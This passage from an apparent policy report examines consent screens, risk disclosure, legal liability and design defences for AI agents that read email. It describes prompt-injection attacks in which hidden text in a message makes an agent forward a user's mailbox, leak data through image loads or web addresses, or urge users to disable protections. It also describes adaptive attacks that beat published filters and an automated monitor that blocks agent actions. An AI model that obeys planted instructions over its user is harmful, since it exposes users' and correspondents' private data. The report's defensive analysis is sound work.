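Some participants seriously misread the numbers. One took a result of 20 people to mean a 1 in 20 chance of identification and described the character as relieved, but the result meant that the post had narrowed the search to 20 people in the world. Another read a result of 100 people as 100% certainty, and a third took it for the highest possible score. The simple ratings did not lead to these mistakes, but people wondered what made a post risky. In 83 stories, the character lacked an explanation of the risk or of what the estimate meant. Participants did not clearly prefer any of the five displays.

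The participants wrote fiction about characters who were already afraid, so their stories can't show how often real users would panic or give up. Their misreadings are stronger evidence, because they had the display in front of them and plenty of time. Users could easily make a similar mistake with a notice that gives an attack success rate of 0.6%, by taking that figure for their own chance of losing data.

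Krsek and colleagues recommend explaining how an attacker could use the information in a post and suggesting ways to reduce the risk without defeating the post's purpose. For a mail agent, that means telling people which permissions they can withhold and still get useful help.

### Security labels on connected devices

Security labels for cameras, speakers and other connected devices list facts about the product, such as how long the maker will supply updates and who receives the data. This avoids the problem of conveying probabilities.

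Emami-Naeini and colleagues have run the main experiments on such labels. For *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?* (2021), they asked 1,371 people to judge imaginary devices by single facts from a label. Facts that the researchers expected to raise perceived risk, such as the sale of data to other companies, generally did so. But people were not always more willing to buy the safer device, sometimes because it seemed less convenient.

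*Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023) reports a study in which 180 participants had a financial incentive to answer honestly, because people can easily say they would pay for security without meaning it. Participants would pay significantly more for better protection. They placed the highest value on cloud storage that didn't identify them and the lowest on multi-factor authentication. This asks for a second proof of identity at login, and participants valued it least mainly because they found it a nuisance. Users may also resist an AI agent that asks for permission before sending every message.

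Singapore has the more established of the two national schemes. By mid-February 2026, six years after the scheme began, 870 products had earned a label, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)*, from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. Singapore and Japan have recognised each other's labels since June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels*. Singapore tracks the number of labelled products, their movement to higher security levels and public awareness, according to an account in Cybersecurity Magazine. These measures show whether makers and shoppers have taken up the label, but not whether criminals break into labelled devices less often.

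Singapore requires every home router on sale to meet the label's lowest level, which includes unique default passwords and software updates, so this protection doesn't depend on shoppers reading the label. Attackers still infected more than 2,700 devices in Singapore, including routers, in an operation uncovered in 2025. The government expects to make the next level compulsory for routers by the end of 2027, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore outlines wholistic plan to strengthen cybersecurity framework* reports that it may do the same for internet-connected cameras.

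American shoppers do not yet have a security label for internet-connected devices. *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), a rule from the US communications regulator, the FCC, set up a voluntary "Cyber Trust Mark" with a QR code linking to more detailed information. The company chosen to run the programme withdrew while the FCC was examining its links to China, and Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reported its replacement in April. In October, an FCC commissioner hoped that labelled products would reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). The label's design and placement were still open for public comment in November (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*).

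The regulator is also deciding how long a certificate should last. A committee of interested parties recommended five years to reduce the burden on manufacturers, but *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that officials prefer three, because threats to connected devices change quickly. Officials may also check baby monitors and home cameras more often. Even three years would be far too long for an agent, because at its 2026 pace Anthropic would release nearly 30 models in that time.

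A label for agents could list security facts that come from the product's design. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a standard record of such facts, including which inputs an agent trusts, which actions need approval and whether it can act on the outside world. A company can state these facts truthfully without predicting what attackers will do, but they would need rechecking whenever the company changed the product.

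### A sample notice for an agent that reads mail

The following 80 words apply these lessons to an invented agent. The blank marks a number that the company would have to supply.

> This assistant will read your mail, including messages from strangers. Hidden text in a message can make it follow the sender's instructions instead of yours, even if you click nothing. It could then forward anything in your mailbox, including other people's messages, and we can't get back what it sends. In our latest tests, __ in 1,000 attacks succeeded. We can't predict how many attacks you will receive. You can limit the damage by sharing only the folders it needs and letting it write drafts but not send them.

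The company can verify the opening sentence from the product's design. Users learn from "including messages from strangers" how an attacker can reach the agent, though the phrase may seem obvious. A company that let its agent read only mail from the user's contacts could change these words, and users could then compare products on a real difference. The restriction would not fully protect users, because a criminal can take over a contact's account.

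PromptArmor's demonstration and many tests support the second sentence. "Can" is accurate because it implies nothing about frequency. "Even if you click nothing" is included because it corrects the belief most likely to mislead people. There was no room to correct another common belief, that antivirus software will help, and interviews might show that leaving this out was the wrong choice.

The sentence about forwarding is also accurate for any agent that can search a whole mailbox and send mail. If anything, it understates the damage, because many websites send password reset links by email, so someone who controls the agent may be able to get into the user's other accounts. The mention of other people's messages gives users information that was missing from all the notices compared at the beginning. "We can't get it back" is true of any copy that has reached a stranger.

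The blank in the notice is hard to fill in honestly. Anthropic's results for one model differed about 800-fold between tests, so a company could make the risk look much higher or lower by choosing the test. Even a fairly chosen test would not tell users their own risk, which also depends on how many attacks they receive. Suppose 3 in 1,000 attacks succeed. If 1 user in 100 receives a single attack in a year, about 3 users in 100,000 will lose mail. If every user receives ten attacks and each has an independent chance of success, about 3,000 in 100,000 will. The notice would be the same in both cases, although the risk differs a thousandfold.

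"We can't predict how many you will receive" is therefore the most important part of that line. Companies could reduce that uncertainty. A mail provider, for example, already scans messages for spam and could publish how many mailboxes in 1,000 received a known kind of injection last year. This figure would be a minimum, since it would omit attacks the scan missed, but it would be the first public measure of exposure in private mail.

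The advice at the end needs checking against the particular product. Withholding folders works only if the software enforces it, because an attacker could override an instruction telling the language model to stay out of them. Draft-only access blocks the simplest way of stealing mail, but an agent that can also open web pages could still leak text by including it in a web address it opens. The company would then have to close that route too or drop the advice.

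The notice doesn't state the agent's benefits, so it would fail as a drug facts box. Users will probably have read about them before reaching this screen, but in the company's own words and without a measured number of hours saved.

A test of the notice should use questions that readers can't answer by repeating it, such as whether it is safer to have the assistant summarise a suspicious email than to open it oneself. Researchers could compare answers from people who had read this notice with answers from people who had read the Windows pop-up's wording, "may impact the performance or security of your device".

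### Whether to leave the number out

Showing users an attack success rate could do more harm than good, because attackers adapt. Anyone who accepted a feature because of Opus 5's low rate in July would still have had that figure in mind after the testers improved their attacker, and would probably have left the feature on. A precise number also looks as if it rests on long experience, as a drug's side-effect rate does.

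A company could print the success rate with a date and a range. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced people's trust in it only slightly, so the company would lose little by admitting uncertainty. But a range from 0.07% to 57% doesn't help anyone decide. If the company uses a vague word instead, readers will imagine a number of their own. On balance, the success rate belongs on a linked page for reviewers and specialists, with the test conditions beside it. The enabling screen should say only that the company can't predict the user's risk.

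Another worry is that any warning, with or without a number, may make people feel safer because it suggests that somebody has thought about the danger. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of American internet users believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. In the HAT-Lab study, some people who saw warnings but missed the attack trusted AI more afterwards. The sample notice could have the same effect, particularly its last sentence. Krsek and colleagues cite evidence that detailed privacy settings can lead people to disclose more, because they take greater control to mean less risk. For example, someone who has carefully chosen three folders may later connect a bank account without worrying about the risk.

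The best reply to both objections is that a notice can tell people how bad an attack would be, what data the agent can reach and how to use it more safely, without giving a probability. This information stays true even if attackers change their methods, and it can be enough for a decision. In the first section's example, the user had to know whether the yearly risk was below 1 in 100. Suppose that user now shares only folders whose theft would cost £200 instead of £20,000. The agent has less to do, so it is worth £120 a year instead of £200. Accepting it makes sense if the yearly risk is below 120 ÷ 200, or 60%. Very few users face a risk near that level, so most could decide sensibly without being given a probability.

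A warning that describes a harm but not its likelihood can also frighten people away from something useful. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, which suggests that people who dread an outcome hardly consider how likely it is. The notice should therefore appear only when an agent requests access to something like a mailbox, not when someone uses it to compare vacuum cleaner prices in a browser with no logged-in accounts.

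Some people can't reduce the possible loss by withholding sensitive mail, because that is the mail they want help with. An agent that can't open clients' correspondence is of little use to a solicitor who wants it sorted. The solicitor would correctly learn from the notice that a theft could expose every client, but the decision would still depend on how often such thefts happen.

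## What informed consent requires and who answers for the harm

A solicitor who wants an AI agent to sort clients' letters has to click to enable it. If a thief later takes the letters, the company that makes the agent can argue that the solicitor knew the risk and accepted it. The click alone doesn't prove this, because the solicitor may not have understood the risk or had a realistic option to refuse. Doctors have dealt with a similar problem for much longer, because patients also sign consent forms before risky procedures.

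### Authorizing a risk and recording a click

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argued that "informed consent" has two different meanings. One is an autonomous authorization, in which a patient intentionally permits a procedure, with substantial understanding and without anyone else largely controlling the choice. Hospitals and courts also use the term for any consent that satisfies their rules, even if the patient did not autonomously authorize the procedure, which Faden and Beauchamp call "effective" consent.

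A patient can genuinely authorize a procedure without giving legally valid consent, or the reverse. In one example, Carol, a 19-year-old, thinks carefully and gives a kidney to her injured twin, but her authorization has no legal effect because the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is 21. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute, a signed form counted as valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient who signed it did not.

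Authorizing an act also involves more than going along with it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not authorized it. People who authorize an act permit someone else to carry it out and take on some responsibility for the result, and according to Faden and Beauchamp, they must understand that they are doing so. Google's help page states that users are responsible for what Gemini does during a task. Users who don't know this can't knowingly accept that responsibility by clicking "Start Task".

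The standard for informed consent is demanding but can be met. It requires substantial rather than full understanding, and people don't need to be told facts they already know. Patients can authorize a doctor to make every decision about their treatment. A user who leaves security to the company could likewise be giving genuine consent, as long as they realise that the company doesn't promise to keep attackers out.

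### Five criteria for an enabling screen

Faden and Beauchamp limited their account of informed consent to medicine and research. Friedman, Felten and Millett (2000) adapted it to software in *Informed Consent Online*, using five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. In *Cookies and web browser design*, the same researchers examined how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer handled cookies over five years from 1995. They found that consent had improved but six problems remained.

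Disclosure means telling people about the benefits and harms they can reasonably expect. Companies describe the risk of file theft, but mostly on support pages. The Windows pop-up fails this criterion because it doesn't mention theft.

Comprehension means that people correctly interpret the information they are given. UXP2's *Model for Informed Consent Online*, a guide for designers, recommends describing choices by their effects instead of their technical mechanisms, and testing whether people understand them. Microsoft asks users to judge their own understanding, but people can believe they understand the information when they have misinterpreted it.

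Consent is voluntary only if nobody coerces or manipulates the user. Microsoft does well here because its setting stays off until an administrator finds it and turns it on. A company that interrupts people with a bright "Turn on" button does worse, though such a nudge is far from coercion.

Competence depends on the task. Faden and Beauchamp point out that an experienced surgeon is probably more competent to consent to an operation than a frightened young soldier. Similarly, someone who runs a large business may be unable to judge what an agent should have access to, while a teenager may judge it well. Doctors can talk to a patient before deciding whether to accept their consent, but Windows checks only whether the person has an administrator account. On a family computer, that account may belong to whoever set it up.

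Agreement requires a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and to withdraw later. Most screens that ask users to enable a feature provide this, but the company keeps changing the agent after the user agrees. A user can authorize future versions in advance, as a patient can authorize a surgeon to deal with whatever the operation reveals, but only if the user knows the agreement is that broad.

On these criteria, a security researcher who turns on the Windows setting probably authorizes the risk, but a user who wants help renaming photos and has read only the pop-up probably doesn't. Microsoft receives the same click from both, so it can't tell from the number of people who enable the feature how many have consented to its risks.

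### What people accept on websites

Much of the evidence on software consent comes from terms of service and cookie notices. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing "quick join". Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should take about 30 minutes to read. They spent 51 seconds on the terms of service, which should take 16 minutes.

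In one study, a network's terms included a clause assigning the user's first-born child to the network. Fortune (2016) reported that 98% of participants missed the "gotcha" clauses. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, as Sovern noted on a consumer law blog, but there is little reason to think busier people read more.

Skipping the terms did not harm the students, because no court would enforce a clause that took anyone's child. People may have learned that unread terms seldom hurt them and that the law will protect them from the worst ones. The law offers less protection with an AI agent, because the harm comes from a criminal who can steal the files whether or not the terms are enforceable. The screen that asks users to enable an agent is much shorter than a privacy policy, so more people will read it. The study is a better guide to how many will read the linked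 pages, where companies put most of the useful information.

Cookie notices resemble enabling screens more closely, because they are short and ask for a choice. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. In one experiment, some visitors saw a list of cookie categories with empty boxes, and others saw it with the boxes already ticked. The researchers compared the results with data from Cookiebot, which supplies cookie notices to other websites. The table counts only people who accepted everything or declined everything.

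| Boxes when the notice appeared | Accepted everything on the German site | Accepted everything on about 2,000 Cookiebot sites |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.16% | 5.59% |
| Already ticked | 83.55% | 98.84% |

The German site showed the notices in rotation, so the two groups should have held similar views about cookies, and the ticks caused the difference in their choices. The Cookiebot figures are less conclusive because each website chose its own design, but they come from about three million decisions and show the same pattern.

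Neither 0.16% nor 83.55% is a good measure of what visitors wanted, because most people who responded submitted the notice as they found it. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on the notice said they did so because it annoyed them. When Utz and colleagues asked what would happen if someone declined cookies, 28 of 94 respondents expected to lose access to the site. Few visitors took part in the survey, so these shares are rough, but they suggest that some people agree because they wrongly believe they have no choice.

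European law has required freely given and informed consent to the use of personal data since 2018, but companies often design consent notices to get the answer they want. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined notices from five major suppliers on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% met the minimum conditions the researchers derived from the law. In a separate experiment with 40 people, removing the reject button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

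People probably think harder about enabling an agent than about accepting cookies, because an agent does something they want. But a company also has more to gain from their agreement, and these studies show how much layout can increase the number of people who agree. A law that requires only a click would give companies no reason to stop using layout this way.

### Solove's case against deciding one request at a time

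Daniel Solove, an American law professor, has long argued that better notices can't solve this problem. His 2013 paper, *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, criticised laws that leave people to weigh the harms and benefits of each use of their data. Even careful people deal with too many organisations to manage their privacy with each one. The harm also often comes from combining data that different companies collected over time, so people can't assess it by considering each request separately.

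Even experts can struggle to make informed choices about privacy. Solove wrote on the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy, that he still couldn't make thoughtful choices after 25 years of studying privacy. To evaluate one organisation, he would need to question its engineers and examine its algorithms, contracts and security, and then do the same for thousands of others.

The problem of numbers is smaller for agents, because few people use more than a handful of them. The problem of combinations is at least as serious, as in the earlier example of the invoices and the uploaded summary. A user who allows file access in March and messaging in June may be making a sensible decision each time, but the two permissions together create a risk that neither carried alone.

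Asking users for consent more often won't necessarily help, because answering each request takes time and attention. Corren suggests that regulators should count this burden on individuals when they write rules, as they already count the cost of regulation to companies.

In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) proposed that the law stop treating most privacy consent as real. People could still agree, but their agreement would give the company only a weak, limited licence. The company would have to obtain consent by suitable means, with stricter methods for higher risks, and respect people's reasonable expectations. It would also have to put users' interests before its own and avoid unreasonable risks to them or to society. If it failed in any of these duties, the consent would be invalid.

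Solove claims that clearer consent can leave people worse off. A company with a record of explicit agreement may feel entitled to do more with their data than one that treats silence as consent. The same could happen with agents. If a company adopted a notice like the sample in the previous section, its users would understand the risk better, but the company could also use the notice to blame them when something went wrong. In an invited reply, Elvy (2024) still looked for ways to make consent more meaningful.

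Solove limits the argument to privacy, where the company itself uses the data. Applying it to attacks by outsiders requires deciding which risks are unreasonable. In Solove's comparison, supermarket shoppers may choose unhealthy food but can't consent to tainted food. Some of the risk of prompt injection resembles unhealthy food, because no developer can yet remove it without removing much of what makes an agent useful. Other risks resemble tainted food, such as the flaw behind PromptArmor's demonstration, which researchers had found months before Anthropic fixed it. Users gained nothing from the delay, so it is hard to see why their consent should cover it.

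### Why adults should be able to say yes

None of this shows that someone else should decide for users. Adults may ride motorcycles or have cosmetic surgery for reasons others find foolish, even though few could state the risk accurately. Solove has doubts about consent but accepts that "autonomy demands at least some freedom to choose" even when people choose badly. Without that freedom, the law would have to regulate almost every use of personal data in detail, including uses people want.

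A regulator would also have to decide with little information. It could obtain test results that users don't have, but it couldn't know how many attackers will email a particular person, and it would know much less about that person's life than they do. A ban would take the agent away from someone whose disability makes typing painful, to prevent a theft that might never happen. That person has a strong claim to decide whether to accept the risk, even if their estimate of it is uncertain.

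Users can also usually refuse. Windows and email both work without agents, so cautious users can wait out an agent's first year while others try it. Those who enable it can switch it off if they have doubts later. Patients can seldom refuse, delay or reverse surgery so easily, yet doctors still leave the decision to them.

This argument is good as long as users can refuse, but companies can make that difficult by bundling a risk users don't want with a benefit they do. Microsoft's single setting for all six Windows folders is a mild example. If a company required people to enable an agent to use its email service, refusing would be much harder, because moving to another address can take months. A user's agreement means more the easier it is to refuse and keep the rest of the product.

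If an agent is on by default, most people who have it won't have chosen it. The German cookie experiment shows how strongly a default can affect the result. Being able to opt out doesn't make the agent the users' choice, any more than leaving the boxes ticked meant that visitors had asked for advertising.

Work is the hardest case because an employee can't easily refuse an agent that their manager introduces, and may not choose what it can read. The employer makes the decision, gains most of the benefit and can get expert advice, so it should also answer for the risk. But the mailbox the agent reads may also contain the employee's own data, such as messages about sick leave. For those messages, Faden and Beauchamp's condition that nobody else controls the choice is not met, even if the employee clicks to agree.

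### People who never saw the screen

The argument from autonomy covers risks that people take for themselves. Friends and clients whose letters are in a user's mailbox haven't agreed to the risk, and neither have the other users of a Windows computer when an administrator turns on agents for everyone. In Faden and Beauchamp's account, people who authorize something exercise whatever rights they have over it. Users have the right to risk their own bank statements, but it is much less clear that they have the right to risk a friend's account of a miscarriage.

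A reasonable reply is that people who send a letter have always had to trust the recipient and accept ordinary carelessness, such as the letter being left on a train. Nobody asks their correspondents before choosing a mail provider, even though its spam filter reads every message too. If users needed permission from everyone who had ever written to them, no one could use an agent for mail.

An AI agent with access to email differs from a careless person mainly in how much it can expose at once and to whom. Someone who leaves a letter on a train exposes one sender to a stranger who probably doesn't care, while a hijacked agent can search ten years of mail for whatever a criminal finds most useful. Even users who assess their own risk perfectly will take too much risk, because they don't count the potential harm to others.

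In the first section's example, an agent was worth £200 a year to a user who would lose £20,000 in a theft. If the theft also cost 50 correspondents £1,000 each, the total loss would be £70,000.

| | User's loss only | Everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | £20,000 | £70,000 |
| Highest acceptable yearly risk | 1 in 100 | 1 in 350 |
| Expected yearly loss if the risk is 1 in 200 | £100 | £350 |

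At a risk of 1 in 200, the user is right to think that they are better off with the agent, but it does more harm than good once their correspondents' losses are included. Better information about the user's own risk would not change the decision, because the user already judges that risk correctly. Either the user would need a reason to count other people's losses, such as a professional duty, or the company would have to reduce the risk for everyone.

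Companies can also object that a user's consent doesn't bind them. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser shopping in customers' Amazon accounts, arguing that Comet needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Amazon can afford lawyers to defend its commercial interest in keeping other firms' agents out of its shop, whereas a user's friends generally can't afford to sue.

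### What American law asks about avoidable harm

In the United States, the main federal rule on unfair treatment of consumers depends partly on whether they could have protected themselves. According to Fair (2019), a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC, the country's consumer protection agency, adopted the modern approach in a policy statement in 1980. An official recalled in an FTC speech that the agency's broader use of its power in the 1970s had alarmed Congress.

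A company accused of unfairly exposing users of its AI agent to attack would probably reply that the users could have left the feature off. The FTC considered a similar defence in 1984, in a case against the tractor maker International Harvester. If a driver opened the fuel cap while the engine was hot, some of its tractors could spray out hot fuel, which could catch fire. Farmers may have known that opening the cap was bad practice, but not what could happen if they did. The FTC found the company's failure to warn them unfair, although very few tractors had injured anyone. It said that people can reasonably avoid a harm only if they know what to do and understand why it is necessary.

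By that reasoning, the wording of the Windows pop-up would be a weak defence. Microsoft's support page would be a stronger one, if the company could show that users saw it. Advice to watch the agent would help a company least, because users can seldom spot an attack in time to stop it.

The company also couldn't avoid responsibility just by blaming the attacker. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to pursue the hotel group Wyndham over poor security after hackers stole guests' card details. An earlier case, against Neovi, suggests that victims don't have to be customers. Neovi ran a website that let people create cheques without properly checking that they controlled the bank account, and criminals used it to draw on strangers' accounts. Those strangers had never visited the site, so declining to use it could hardly have protected them. People are in much the same position when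 an AI agent leaks messages they sent to its user.

An agent's benefits count in the company's favour and could be decisive if the company had taken every reasonable precaution. The FTC does not appear to have tested the rule on a hijacked consumer agent. Its main recent statement on AI, the proposal of July 1, addresses a different problem. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the agency warns that companies may deceive consumers if they distort an AI system's outputs for undisclosed purposes. In an injection, an outsider distorts the output against the company's wishes. A false promise that an agent is secure could still be deceptive under the ordinary rules.

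Individuals can't sue under the federal unfairness rule, so they depend on the FTC to act or must use state law and their contract with the company. Herrine writes in *Unfairness, Reconstructed* that for four decades American regulators mostly saw their job as helping consumers make informed choices, and that some later turned to broader rules for whole industries. For AI agents, an official who follows the older approach would ask for a clearer consent screen, which helps users only if they can judge the risk after reading it.

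### What changes in Europe in December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives users a claim that depends much less on what they clicked. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a company's servers. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

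A company can't exclude this liability in its terms of service, and a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. If a criminal exploits a weakness in the product, the maker still owes the victim full compensation, but a court may reduce the amount if the victim was also at fault. A company might argue, for example, that the user ignored clear advice to keep tax records away from the agent.

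The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data. Its greatest limitation is that it doesn't cover a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss by itself, and prompt injection often causes both.

| What the hijacked agent does | Is it covered by the directive? | Other possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photos | Yes | Contract with the company |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the data is professional | Contract with the company |
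| Sends a medical letter to a stranger | Only if it causes medically recognised harm, such as depression | Data protection law |
| Pays a criminal | No, because the loss is purely financial | Refund, if the bank accepts that the payment was unauthorised |

Even for deleted photos, a court would have to decide how much resistance to injection people may expect. If every agent on the market sometimes fails, a company could argue that nobody can expect perfect security. The victim could answer that a competitor's product stopped the same attack. A court could much more easily find a defect if the company had known about the flaw for months than if nobody had seen the attack before.

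Another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for products before anyone is harmed. Most of its duties apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, supply products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix problems that appear later. The act covers software that people install, and browsers and operating systems face stricter checks than most products. It generally doesn't cover web-only services, so an agent built into Chrome is more clearly covered than one that users reach through a website.

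It is unclear how regulators will apply the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities to prompt injection. Every company that makes an agent knows that some injections work, so a strict reading would keep almost all agents that open outside content off the market. Regulators are more likely to ask whether the company has assessed the risk and reduced it as far as it reasonably can, because the act ties its requirements to a risk assessment. Regulators and the company would then decide how much risk is acceptable, rather than the user.

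Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers that learn of an attack actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, and must also inform affected users. If regulators treat successful prompt injections as exploited vulnerabilities, these reports could provide some of the missing evidence about how often real attacks occur, though they will include only detected attacks.

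The two laws also work together, because a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage that occurred. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and relax the burden of proof when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove their case. This could matter a great deal after an injection, because the agent's log may contain only a normal, authorised request.

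For leaked letters, the more useful law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people claim compensation if an organisation's breach of the rules causes them harm, including distress. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's highest court ruled that fear of data misuse can count as harm if the person proves they suffered it. It also ruled that the organisation must prove its security was appropriate. The GDPR doesn't apply to people handling mail for purely personal purposes, so someone whose friend's agent leaked a letter would have to claim compensation from the company behind the agent.

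A solicitor in Dublin has no such exemption. If an agent leaked the clients' letters, the solicitor could not claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, and the clients could demand to know why the agent had access to them. The solicitor would then have to show that the firm's security was appropriate, using whatever the company had disclosed about how well the agent resists attack.

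## Designs that leave less for the user to judge

The solicitor would have less to explain if the agent could read the clients' letters but not send them anywhere. Microsoft similarly blocked Office macros by default. Planted instructions are harder to block cleanly than macros, but designers can limit what the agent can do, have a program check its actions, or help users give narrower permissions.

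### Closing the routes by which data leaves

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that leaves ChatGPT few ways to send stolen data to an attacker. Text that an attacker has planted can still reach ChatGPT when the setting is on. OpenAI introduced the setting in February 2026 for organisations such as businesses and universities, and extended it to personal accounts on June 4.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the restrictions. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so it can't contact a live site and include the user's data in the request. It may not show images in its answers, because fetching a picture from an attacker's server can leak data in the same way. Agent mode and deep research, which compiles long reports from the web, are unavailable. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis, and on personal accounts it loses live access to outside services.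 Users can still upload their own files and generate images.

The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concluded that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. ChatGPT could still explain an uploaded contract, for example, but it could not book a train.

OpenAI calls the restrictions "deterministic", meaning they work the same way every time. Willison (2026) welcomed them because they don't rely on an AI system that a clever attack could also fool. A filter, by contrast, has to recognise each attack. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 14 times will probably get through at least once.

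Determined attackers have often beaten filters. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes an October 2025 paper in which researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They adapted their methods to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original tests of most of the defences had found success rates near zero. A separate group of 500 people, competing for $20,000 in prizes, defeated all 12. Companies have improved their filters since then, but the result is a good reason to ask how a filter's maker tested it.

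A fixed block can also fail if its designers overlook a way for data to get out. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents data theft, and warns of risks from connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. The setting doesn't change network access in Codex. It also doesn't stop planted text from distorting an answer, so a contract containing such text could still make ChatGPT misreport the notice period.

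Users have to decide whether they need the setting. OpenAI recommends it for people who handle sensitive data, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described them as having "an elevated risk profile" because of who they are or what they work on. A solicitor can decide this much more easily than they can assess attack success rates, though people who have never thought of themselves as targets may get it wrong.

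Personal users also have to decide when to make exceptions, because they can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This makes the setting more convenient, but people will be most tempted to turn it off when a task needs both a private file and the live web. Planted text could also make ChatGPT advise them to turn it off to finish the task.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Lockdown Mode follows from an account of how agents lose data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can steal a user's data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

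Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for developers. Until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three abilities in one session: processing untrustworthy content, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and communicating externally or changing something. Because the third ability includes making changes, the rule covers harm such as deleted files as well as theft.

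Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. In the example, a spam message contains instructions for the assistant to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. The table shows three ways to stop this, what the user would have to judge under each, and the drawback for the user.

| Limit on Email-Bot | What the user still has to judge | What the user gives up |
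|---|---|---|
| It reads mail only from trusted senders | Whom to trust, although a criminal can take over a friend's account | Help with mail from strangers |
| It has no access to private data | What counts as private | Most help with a real inbox |
| It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Whom to trust, or whether each draft is safe | Replies sent without the user's involvement |

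For tasks that need all three properties, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check. Human approval brings back the permission prompt, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

Developers can sometimes avoid asking the user by changing what an agent can do partway through a task. In one of Meta's examples, an agent starts with access to the internet but not to private systems. It can open those systems only after permanently losing its ability to communicate. A holiday planner could likewise research hotels first, then lose its ability to communicate before opening the family's calendar.

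Willison called the rule the best practical advice available to developers, but he soon found a flaw in its diagram, which labelled the combination of untrusted content and the ability to change things as "safe". Posting as simonw in *New prompt injection papers*, he pointed out that this combination can do harm even without access to private data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security measures.

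### Whether a lay user could apply the rule

Willison wrote about the trifecta partly for users, because a company can secure its own product but can't control which tools people connect to it. He told users to avoid the dangerous combination themselves. This is more reasonable than telling them to watch for suspicious actions, because they can do it before the agent starts work, but they still have to recognise all three properties.

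Most people can tell that a mailbox is private, but fewer will think of it as untrusted, because they regard it as theirs. Anyone who knows the address can send text to it. A mailbox that an agent can read therefore has two of the properties, since it contains both private data and untrusted text.

Outside communication is the hardest to recognise. Sending an email obviously counts, but an agent can also pass on data by loading an image or giving the user a link to click. Willison says the ways to do this are "almost limitless". Sending a text is a single, familiar action, yet the Android users whom Felt and colleagues interviewed could only guess whether an app could do it secretly.

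A lay user could probably remember the Rule of Two but not apply it to an unfamiliar set of tools. The product could do most of the checking. Meta suggests labeling each tool with the properties it has, so that software can allow an action, refuse it or ask for approval. If a user added a web-browsing tool to a mail agent, the product would then warn them that the combination was dangerous.

### Anthropic's automated approval

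Anthropic's auto mode keeps the agent's abilities and has a second program judge how the agent uses them. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced it in March as a preview for teams of programmers. On August 14, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the same plans the next week.

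The program checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Safe actions go ahead without a prompt. If the program blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way or asks the user. In Claude Code, the agent switches to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users therefore see few prompts until something unusual happens. This should reduce habituation, but the cases they then see may be the hardest to judge.

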